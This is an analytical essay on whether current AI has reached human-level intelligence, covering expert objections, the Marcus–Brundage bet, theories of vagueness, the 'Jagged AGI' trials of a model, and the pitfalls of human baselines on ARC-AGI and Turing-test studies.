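LeCun argues that machines can't do some things that most people can, and that they need far more experience to learn them. One user objected that a 17-year-old learner has already had 17 years of training, which weakens the comparison of learning times. Another pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun also holds the machine to a higher standard than the person, since few teenagers can drive in all conditions after 20 hours of practice. But his example of the child doesn't have that problem, and it is a serious objection to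 the claim that AI has reached human level for anyone who counts physical skills as part of intelligence.

Hassabis instead lists mental abilities that AI lacks. In April he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Continual learning means keeping what one learns from new experience and using it later. A person who makes a mistake at work on Monday can avoid it on Friday, but a language model doesn't automatically update its underlying knowledge after each experience. It can also lose track of important details in a long conversation. The complaint about reasoning and consistency is that models solve difficult mathematical problems but still make basic logical mistakes.

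Hassabis expects researchers to solve these problems soon. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested about 2030. He has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer". He shares the yes side's view of where AI is heading but doesn't think it has reached human level yet.

His list has an advantage over LeCun's examples because almost everyone would call the abilities on it mental. People who answer yes can respond with Duffy's comparison to neurological patients. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 does not close the gap in continual learning. Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived, concedes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that what Astra learns during such a test "dies with the run".

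In 2025 Goertzel, who made "AGI" the title of his book, called OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro "a remarkable technical achievement" but denied that it was AGI. TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI* presents his view as a warning not to confuse brilliant models with true independent thinking. If independent thinking means creativity, a model showed it in 2026 by finding a solution to the unit distance problem that mathematicians had missed, which is strong evidence against extending his verdict to newer models. If it means choosing which questions to pursue, that result is much weaker evidence, and his objection remains.

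### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Critics of AI often leave unclear what would change their minds. Marcus was clearer in December 2024, when he bet Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins.

They say that ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, two require expertise, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The order of their list suggests which tasks belong to each group.

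| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow and explain a new film; do the same for a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write books that could win a Pulitzer; write screenplays that could win an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize; convert mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check |

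The prize-level books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so LeCun's objection doesn't affect the bet. They allow some tailoring of a system to a task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

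When Astra launched, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, according to a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. But a brief news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports him as saying that Astra met one or two of his ten criteria, without naming them. The judges have not announced a count.

Later results are relevant to at least two tasks. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, but it uses small puzzle environments rather than "almost any new video game". AI systems have also written enormous amounts of Lean code, but the proof-conversion task requires a system to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, which is different from writing its own proofs in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might count as a discovery of Nobel quality, but Alpöge contributed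 too much to it for it to meet the terms of the bet.

The threshold is well above the human level because Marcus and Brundage combined criteria for AGI with criteria for matching leading humans. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have six successes and still need two from the last row. Hardly any individual could do eight of the ten, and an ordinary adult might manage four.

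They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that seven would show its absence. Failure in the bet would therefore not by itself support a no.

### When it is fair to raise the standard

Chen and colleagues complain that critics respond to each AI success by asking for something harder. They call this a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The complaint is familiar, and a 2024 blog post used a version of it as its title, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*. Chen and colleagues also object that critics demand more of AI than they demand of any individual person.

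Forrester makes both complaints about Marcus, saying that he helped to develop a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint that his threshold is too high is fair if one treats the tasks as requirements for AGI. The complaint that he shifted the debate is weaker, because he agreed to the ten tasks in 2024, before the definition appeared in 2025. He had raised his threshold by then, since the $100,000 bet he proposed in 2022 in response to Musk's claims required only three successes out of five. But there is no sign that he raised it because a system had met the old one.

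Legg and Hutter offer a way to separate fair changes from unfair ones, by distinguishing a concept from the tests for it. They compare intelligence with randomness. A random sequence has no pattern, but a researcher can check only for particular patterns. If randomness were defined as passing those checks, a patterned sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. The right response is to find better checks and keep the concept the same.

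By this reasoning, a critic may replace a test that turned out not to measure what it was meant to. Deep Blue, for example, showed that fast search was enough to win at chess, but it could not play if the rules changed. That inability is a reason, apart from its victory, to think that chess is a poor test of general intelligence. Similarly, Eugene Goostman fooled some judges with conversational tricks, which is a reason to want longer conversations and better judges.

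It is unfair to reject a test only because a machine has passed it, or to call a standard "human-level" when it compares machines with Nobel laureates rather than ordinary adults. A new standard is too high if most adults would fail it and nobody would conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

A critic can also avoid suspicion by stating a test's limits beforehand. Kamradt says the ARC Prize Foundation made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with that position. But a critic who says in advance that every test is insufficient can never be proved wrong, so critics also have to say what would be enough.

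Settling on a definition early does not make it a good one, either. Forrester published its definition in August 2025 and kept to it when Astra appeared. But its first stage of AGI sets a low standard for something called "general", because a system only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision.

The yes side can also move the standard, by lowering it. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors accuse it of doing this when it accepts benchmark scores in place of flexibility, and Story's objection about bodily tasks is similar. Anyone who wants to drop a requirement also needs a reason other than that current systems fail it. Hawking's case gives such a reason for dropping movement. There is no equally clear reason to drop the ability to learn from experience and retain what was learned, which nearly every adult has and which Hassabis named months before Astra appeared.

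## The case that only a qualified answer is true

People who answer yes and people who answer no accuse each other of using the wrong standard. A third group thinks that "human-level intelligence" doesn't refer to a single standard, so neither a plain yes nor a plain no is true. There are three reasons for thinking this. The question may be ambiguous, in which case it is several questions with different answers. It may be vague, in which case it is one question but current AI is a borderline case. Or the concept may be defective and need to be repaired or dropped.

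The reasons call for different responses. If someone asks whether a shop is near the bank, the listener can ask whether they mean a river bank or a financial one, and then answer. If someone asks whether a man of middling height is tall, there is no second meaning to ask about, and measuring him to the millimetre won't help. Early chemists wrongly thought that burning things released a substance they called phlogiston. If someone asks how much phlogiston a log contains, the best response is to stop using the word.

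### Ambiguity

*Turing cycles* says that Chen and his colleagues get some details wrong, but it objects more to their question than to their argument. The post says they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term people needed only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all sorts of machine learning. "AGI" now brings to mind the talking robots of science fiction, and people often use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". Chen's group distinguishes general intelligence from superintelligence, but readers who associate "AGI" with such robots may still think the group is claiming much more than it intends.

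The post also warns against treating intelligence as one sort of thing, a mistake it finds throughout 20th-century intelligence testing.

People can agree on what a system does and still disagree about what to call it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives an example from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed on what the model did but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. The paper also mentions a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Those definitions show that the term is ambiguous only if they give different answers about the same system, since people can describe one thing in many ways.

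*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes an imaginary company that announces an AI system, which then fails to multiply 317 by 913 or to memorise a phone number. The company explains that its AI is human-level, and that most people can't do those things either. This system would match people, including their limitations, but would disappoint anyone who expected AGI. A system could also be generally intelligent without being able to do everything people can do with their intelligence. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) uses the term "human-capable AGI" for a system that meets both conditions.

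Arguments caused by ordinary ambiguity, such as the different meanings of "bank", end once people notice the ambiguity. People still argue over "intelligence", and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers an explanation based on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested" concepts. These are complex concepts that express approval, and rival groups keep applying them in their own way while knowing that others disagree. If "intelligence" is one, listing its senses won't stop the argument, because each side wants the word for its own sense.

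The answer "yes in one sense, no in another" also gives a reader little information until someone names the senses, which *Turing cycles* doesn't do. Its description of intelligence as a tangle of abilities may not even show that "intelligence" is ambiguous, since health also depends on many things and "healthy" doesn't have a separate meaning for each of them.

### Vagueness

*Semantic Indecision* (Grinsell 2017), a linguistics dissertation on vagueness, uses "healthy" as its main example. Whether someone is healthy depends on blood pressure, cholesterol and much else. Grinsell says that speakers call someone healthy who ranks high enough on enough of the important dimensions. But nobody has set how high a ranking must be, or on how many dimensions. He traces the resulting vagueness to mathematical limits on combining several rankings into one. "Intelligent" plausibly works the same way.

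Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, which Grinsell illustrates with cities. A city with one inhabitant is little, and a little city is still little after gaining one more. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a city of eight million is little. A similar argument works for AI. A pocket calculator lacks human-level intelligence, and one more small skill is never enough to give a machine human-level intelligence, so a machine with every human skill lacks it too. The conclusion is absurd, but it is hard to say at which skill the argument goes wrong.

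The philosopher David Lewis, whom Grinsell quotes, described vagueness as "semantic indecision". For example, people could draw the border of the Australian outback in many places, and nobody has tried to enforce one of them.

#### Supervaluationism

Supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, turns this idea into a rule about truth. A way of making a word precise is admissible if it fits what the word already means. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

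Suppose the admissible cut-offs for a little city lie between 100,000 and 300,000 inhabitants. A city of 5,000 is then little on every cut-off, and New York is little on none. "A city of 200,000 is little" is true on some cut-offs and false on others, so it is neither true nor false.

This also deals with the paradox. Wherever one puts the cut-off, one more inhabitant makes a difference at some point. The claim that one more inhabitant never makes a difference is therefore false on every cut-off, and so it is false. But nobody can name the inhabitant who makes the difference, because which inhabitant it is depends on the cut-off.

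Oddly, the theory counts "This city is either little or not little" as true even when neither half is true, because the whole sentence is true on every cut-off. The range of admissible cut-offs is also vague. If 300,000 is admissible, it is hard to see why 300,001 isn't.

For AI, each admissible way of making the words precise is a reading that specifies all six open points. "Current AI has human-level intelligence" is true only if it is true on every admissible reading, and false only if it is false on every one. So if AI passes on at least one admissible reading and fails on at least one other, neither a plain yes nor a plain no is true, and only a qualified answer is.

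#### Epistemicism

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, an exact number of inhabitants separates little cities from the rest, so every sentence about a borderline case is either true or false. The paradox fails because one of its steps is false, though nobody can find out which. Critics doubt that people's loose use of "little" could determine an exact number.

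If epistemicism is correct, either "yes" or "no" is true even if AI is a borderline case. The side that gives the true answer is right only by luck, and further tests of the system would not reveal which side that is. A qualified answer is then the most anyone could know, but it is not the only true answer.

Studying AI can't show which of the two theories is right. But on both theories, nobody is in a position to assert a plain yes or no about a borderline case, so a reader with no view on the philosophy of vagueness can still ask whether current AI is such a case.

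### A defective concept

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites an early version of the complaint that the concept is at fault. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called intelligence a meaningless concept "in and of itself", so it could still have meaning relative to particular tasks. Two papers from 2026 develop the complaint, one by repairing the concept of AGI and one by replacing it.

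#### Majumdar's repair

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI. People differ greatly in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to add up abilities. He says that claims to have AGI are undefined, not false, until someone supplies what is missing. He replaces "A is AGI" with a statement that has several blanks:

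AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

A is the system, T is a set of tasks, and μ is a probability distribution giving the chance of drawing each task. Π measures performance, and B is the budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. The system has to meet nine conditions. The simplest, breadth, requires it to reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with at least a set probability, such as 95 per cent. Other conditions require it to learn from limited practice, benefit from earlier tasks and judge its own chance of success accurately.

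Majumdar then proves that the answer depends on the task distribution μ. A system that does one task well and another badly passes if μ always selects the first task and fails if μ always selects the second. Nobody would propose such extreme distributions, since a test with one task can't measure breadth. The proof shows that a claim of AGI must specify a distribution, but not that reasonable distributions give different answers for any actual system.

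He also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can make a system fail, but his theorem covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. A system that exceeds its target by a comfortable margin can still meet it despite small disagreements about which tasks matter. For example, if a system has to succeed on 95 per cent of tasks and succeeds on 98 per cent, slightly more than 3 per cent of the weight would have to shift to tasks it fails before it missed the target.

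He also uses Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs. He concludes that no program could determine correctly, for every possible system, whether the system's code is AGI. Researchers can still test one system on a sample of tasks and draw a conclusion with reasonable confidence.

Majumdar's blanks cover most of the six open points. None of them specifies a reference group, because the speaker chooses the required scores, which need not come from human performance. Majumdar also decides in advance that only behaviour counts. His proposal therefore supports a qualified answer, but to a question about AGI that no longer mentions people.

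#### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, one of them LeCun, want researchers to give up AGI as a goal (*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). They argue that human intelligence isn't general, because evolution fitted people for tasks that mattered to their survival. It feels general only because people can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better.

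Hassabis and Musk had already objected to this argument in December 2025. They said that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

The reply is convincing about all possible problems, but it doesn't show that the question of human-level intelligence is flawed. Even if human intelligence is a collection of specialised skills, one can still ask whether a machine's collection is as good. LeCun can consistently deny that people are general and point out, as he did in November, that AI has not mastered driving. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that matching people is too narrow a goal. That may be a good reason to build something else, but it doesn't settle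 whether AI has already matched people.

Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They propose to measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. One merit of this measure is that it directly tests learning, which Hassabis names among AI's weaknesses. But the new term still needs a specified reading, because "exceed humans" again doesn't specify which humans, and the four admit that they haven't defined which tasks are useful.

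### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In November 2026 he wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that Fable is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He took AGI to mean an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs.

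Some of his trials went very well. From a single prompt, Fable made a video entirely in code, which he thought was at the level of a human expert. He also asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

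Mollick then asked Fable for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before the projects go out to bid. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick said the plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before launching the business, so the trial shows that Fable can plan one but didn't test whether it can run one.

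According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable did poorly on Vending-Bench, a simulated business where a model has to buy stock and make money. It paid 40 per cent more for goods and struggled with memory. It also treated customers' complaints and suppliers' failures as possible tests, which may have made it more cautious than it would be with a real business.

In another trial, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website with a piece on each of 35 major works. Mollick checked it, partly with other AI models, and found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable also explained the poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed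 it out.

The last of these trials was original research. Fable chose a question about the cost of registering a company and found two natural experiments. It estimated that registrations rose about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17 per cent when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. It ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. Fable also didn't preregister the study (publicly commit to a method in advance), although Mollick had asked it to.

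These trials were informal, and Mollick chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) found them convincing but couldn't afford to use Fable long enough to repeat them.

Mollick's answer is still easier to check than most, because he names the system, the people and the kind of task. But he doesn't say how much help the system may have, which affects his results. The Auden website is probably a success if an editor's comments are allowed, but a failure if Fable has to get the tone right by itself. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model, his instructions or a difference in taste.

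Strictly speaking, "almost" means that the answer on his definition is a narrow no. The label "Jagged AGI" doesn't make this clear. He had already used it in April 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), for the much weaker models o3 and Gemini 2.5. He meant then that AI was superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. By November 2026 he thought that simple errors were no longer the main problem. Because he has used the same label for systems released more than a year apart, a reader needs his definition and his list of failures to know what he is claiming.

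### Whether current AI is a clear case

Chen and his colleagues can accept that "general intelligence" is vague and still answer yes, because they rely on clear cases rather than an exact threshold. This is reasonable, since we can know that a man of 2.1 metres is tall without having a cut-off for tallness. If current AI is an equally clear case of general intelligence, vagueness is no reason to qualify the answer.

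In supervaluationist terms, a clear case is one that passes on every admissible reading. The evidence from olympiads and conversation shows that current models pass on some readings, but not that they pass on a reading that requires a system to keep what it learns from experience, as nearly every adult does. Chen and his colleagues would have to argue that such a reading is inadmissible.

Disagreement among informed people is only weak evidence that AI is not a clear case. Some of them have money at stake, and Chen's group thinks many sceptics are biased in favour of humans. People can also disagree about a clear case because they have not kept up with what the systems can do.

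### Which readings are admissible

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus would reject many of the readings that favour a yes, on the ground that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. The term's history does rule out some readings, such as one that counts a chess program as AGI, because nobody who helped establish the term used it for a machine that can do only one thing.

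History doesn't narrow the choice to one reading, though. *Generative AI vs. AGI* says that "AGI" has several closely related meanings and no broadly accepted precise definition, "in spite of its history in the research world". History constrains the meaning of "human-level intelligence" less than that of "AGI". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) finds wide agreement on generality among those who prefer the term "AGI", but notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that human-level intelligence has to be general. Meanings also change. If *Turing cycles* is right that people didn't call neural networks "AI" in the 1990s, a strict appeal to original meaning would imply that today's language models aren't AI.

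Clear cases are a better guide. Whatever "human-level intelligence" means, ordinary adults have it and pocket calculators don't, so an admissible reading has to give those results. This excludes a reading that requires perfect reliability or discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. It also excludes a simple average of uncapped scores, because a calculator's enormous score for arithmetic could offset its inability to do anything else.

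An admissible reading should also treat people and machines alike. If the people in the comparison may use notes and correct their mistakes, the machine should be allowed to as well. And if one system passes under a reading, any system that is at least as good in every relevant respect has to pass too.

More than one reading can meet these conditions. One reading might require a model to match ordinary adults on most mental tasks done at a computer. A stricter one might require it to match them on every mental ability that nearly all adults have, including learning from experience and retaining what they learn. Ordinary adults pass on both readings, and calculators fail on both. Current models plausibly pass on the first, but they fail on the second as long as they can't retain what they learn. If both readings are admissible, supervaluationism implies that neither a plain yes nor a plain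 no is true.

The yes side's best reply is to point to people who are clearly intelligent but fail on the stricter reading. Duffy mentions neurological patients who have trouble forming new memories, and they may be such people. If so, a reading that requires new learning is too strict, and the no side has to find another requirement that these patients meet and current models don't. One candidate is Conner's requirement that a system form its own goals.

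## Which people and which tasks AI is compared with

Ordinary adults are the safest group to compare AI with, because nobody doubts that they have human-level intelligence. Many claims about AI rely on some other group, often without naming it. Mollick compared Fable with experts, and four of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. On many benchmarks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), "superhuman" means only that a model got more questions right than people do on average, a standard that about half of all people also meet.

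### One result, five reference groups

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, shows how much the comparison depends on which people are chosen. Contestants work on six hard problems over two days, for a maximum of 42 points. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The olympiad's markers graded DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI's score was the company's claim, based on marking by three former medallists.

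These models were far above the level of the average adult, since most adults, probably including most well-educated ones, could not solve any of the problems. The comparison with experts is unclear, because professional mathematicians don't enter the contest and do a different kind of work. An olympiad problem has a known solution that a contestant can find in a few hours, while a research problem may have no known solution and can take years. The models fell short of the best contestants, a few of whom got full marks, and of the contestants as a group, who between them solved all six problems.

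A model can do better than all of humanity on a single problem. In 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which no mathematician had managed to do in 80 years. But this doesn't make it better than all mathematicians at mathematics, just as an olympiad contestant who solves the hardest problem may still lose to another on the other five.

People often compare AI with humanity as a whole by accident. If a company compares its model with doctors on medical questions, lawyers on legal questions and physicists on physics, it is comparing the model with a team of experts, none of whom could match the others outside their own field. In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy explains that programs can in theory be combined, whereas one person can learn only a few fields and people can't merge what they have learned. He thought in 2020 that a single agent with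 the abilities of all that year's programs would outperform any one person on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole.

His average covers every possible problem, including vast numbers that nobody has reason to solve, so it is a poor guide to the tasks people care about. But the distinction between one person and everyone is useful, and readers who overlook it can misread a widely reported benchmark.

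### ARC-AGI-2 and its two human scores

Each task in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, includes a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule is to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who each worked alone at a computer. The participants made 13,405 attempts to complete a grid and got 62 per cent right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average human score of 60 per cent on its *ARC-AGI-2* page. The benchmark's leaderboard, however, lists a "human panel" at 100 per cent, because each task was solved by at least two people within two attempts. About nine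 or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*.

On ARC-AGI-2, 60 per cent is roughly what one typical test-taker scored, while 100 per cent is what a group scored when it got credit for any task that two of its members solved. The blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that this makes the leaderboard misleading. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100 per cent on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems. The leaderboard's human figure for the older ARC-AGI-1, 98 per cent, was one person's score, so it isn't comparable with the 100 per cent for ARC-AGI-2.

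According to the post, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, well above the average test-taker and well below the panel. The system therefore does at least as well as a typical person on this test, but it cannot solve everything that people can solve.

For a weaker system, even the choice of average can change the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent, below Epoch's figure of 60. But the post estimates that people averaged 53 per cent or less on the 120 tasks used for the ranking, because on average about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it. By that estimate, GPT-5.2 was level with people. Chollet and colleagues also give an average of 75 per cent, which is probably higher, according to the post, because it includes many easier training tasks.

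The panel's perfect score also partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least part of it, and according to the post they dropped more than 300 that failed this test. Some very hard tasks would have passed by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, the chance that two or more succeed is about 26 per cent. The perfect score therefore means that some people can do each remaining task, but not that a typical person could.

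A group's score also rises with its size if a task counts as solved when any member solves it. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of ARC-AGI-1, gave each task to about ten people recruited online, and for 98.8 per cent of the tasks at least one of them succeeded. A larger group would presumably have scored higher, but the average score per person doesn't rise with group size in this way. A claim that "people" can solve a benchmark is therefore incomplete without the number who tried each task.

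AI programs also score higher when their results are pooled. In a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, the best program solved 20 per cent of the hidden tasks, but 49 per cent were solved by at least one program. If human results are pooled, the fair comparison is with pooled AI results.

The difference between ordinary adults and experts seems to matter little on ARC-AGI-2. Participants varied a good deal in speed and accuracy, but Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between performance and occupation, programming skill or background in mathematics. Participants reported these facts about themselves, so the finding doesn't prove that training makes no difference, but it suggests that a panel of engineers would not have scored much higher than a panel of shop workers.

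### How human baselines go wrong

The human scores used as a baseline depend on how researchers run the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, says a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. It should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between their test and the AI's. If the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI's score, the report should justify the choice. A report without a human baseline should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible, and offer another point of comparison.

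The ARC-AGI-2 panel shows why that justification matters, because its score of 100 per cent is neither an average nor the measure that the leaderboard uses for AI. It is also not entirely clear who was recruited. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* describes the participants as members of the general public in San Diego, but the blog post points to another page that appears to call them "STEM professionals", meaning people who work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

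The way participants are paid can lower human scores, even when the pay is generous. Chollet and colleagues paid participants between $115 and $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Because the session had a fixed length, participants could earn more by skipping hard tasks than by working on them. The median time for a solved task was 2.2 minutes, so someone who spent ten minutes on one hard task could have solved about four others instead. The study also counted looking at a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a participant who looked briefly at a hard task and skipped it could lower the human average without having really tried.

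Ambiguous questions cause a different problem. ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts partly because some tasks have more than one reasonable answer. The post's author wondered whether people scored so low because they often had to guess which answer the designers wanted. This is probably not the main reason, because Gemini scored 85 per cent and guessing would rarely take a system that far. More likely, many tasks are hard for people.

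These faults make people look weaker than they are, but a badly chosen group can also make them look stronger. The first human scores for ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks, 97 and 98 per cent, came from only two people, who were not chosen at random. In a later study, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64 per cent on the public evaluation tasks, which are generally easier than the hidden ones. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent with a low computing budget and 88 per cent with a high one, above the online average but below both of the original testers.

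Using only a few people is also a problem when the right answer is a matter of opinion, such as whether a comment is offensive. Researchers often treat those people's view as the correct answer and score a model against it, but a model that disagrees with three people may still agree with most people. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* finds that the usual one to five people per item is often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten.

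Data on human performance is improving. The ARC Prize Foundation tested 458 people on ARC-AGI-3 and released the data, as it explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Readers still have to choose which group to compare AI with, but better data lets them work out the score for that group.

### GPT-4.5 in the imitation game

Another way to avoid a faulty baseline is to have a person and a machine take the same test side by side. Jones and Bergen (2026) did this with a version of Turing's game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The second author is Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment.

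The interrogator sat at a split screen and exchanged typed messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one AI. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was human. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The researchers analysed just over 1,000 games, with a median of eight messages each.

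Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73 per cent of the time. A score of 50 per cent would have meant that they couldn't tell the two apart. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56 per cent. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators were paying attention. It scored 23 per cent.

The result depended heavily on the prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The successful prompt told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A shorter prompt told the model only to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background. With that prompt, its score fell to 36 per cent, which was not significantly better than ELIZA's in either group of participants. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*,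 is that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

This ability is smaller than it may sound, but most people would need no such instructions. The human witnesses, however, received no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The 73 per cent result therefore doesn't show that the model is more humanlike than people.

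Because five minutes might be too short to identify a machine, the researchers repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored 59 per cent, only slightly better than chance. The lower score could be due to the extra time, the different model or both, but interrogators still couldn't reliably pick out the human.

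Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, which limits what the result can show about intelligence. Some thought ELIZA was human because it was rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Interrogators who judged a witness human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were among the most often right. A model that answered every question brilliantly would have been recognised as a machine, much as slow arithmetic would reveal that Turing's man was human. Bergen now says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

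The study supports a narrow yes. In a short typed conversation, judged by people with no special training, a suitably instructed model can pass for an ordinary adult. The study doesn't compare the model with experts or test most of what ordinary adults do besides chatting.

### Exams, computer work and whole jobs

Most other tests also draw on a narrow range of tasks. Exams are a particularly bad sample of human ability because they are designed to rank people. Nobody sets an exam on recognising a friend's face or following a conversation in a noisy room, since nearly everyone would pass. Yampolskiy observes that people call such things easy because they come naturally, and call Go or the violin hard because few people master them. An exam leaves out the easy things, so a machine can pass it without being able to do them.

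This also makes an exam score weaker evidence of broad ability for a machine than for a student. A student who does well in a medical exam can almost certainly also notice that a patient is crying, find the right room and remember yesterday's conversation. Examiners can't assume that a machine with the same score has those abilities.

A different choice of tasks can be just as unfair to people. Yampolskiy cites software that could predict people's age, sex and smoking habits from photographs of their retinas, which no person can do. He also cites the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. People were much worse at the problem when researchers asked for the longest route instead, and did worse than one of the simplest possible computer rules, which is to always go to the farthest point. A test made up of such tasks would absurdly put every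 human being below human level, so the comparison has to use tasks that people can generally do or learn.

Computer work is closer to what people do all day, and it doesn't require a body. Astra can often operate a computer, scoring 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, but it does much worse when it has to complete a chain of connected steps, scoring 41.4 per cent on multistep business workflows. Both tests use selected tasks with clear endings. A job also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and clients, and noticing when the instructions no longer make sense. Mollick's trial business, which he never launched, tested little of this.

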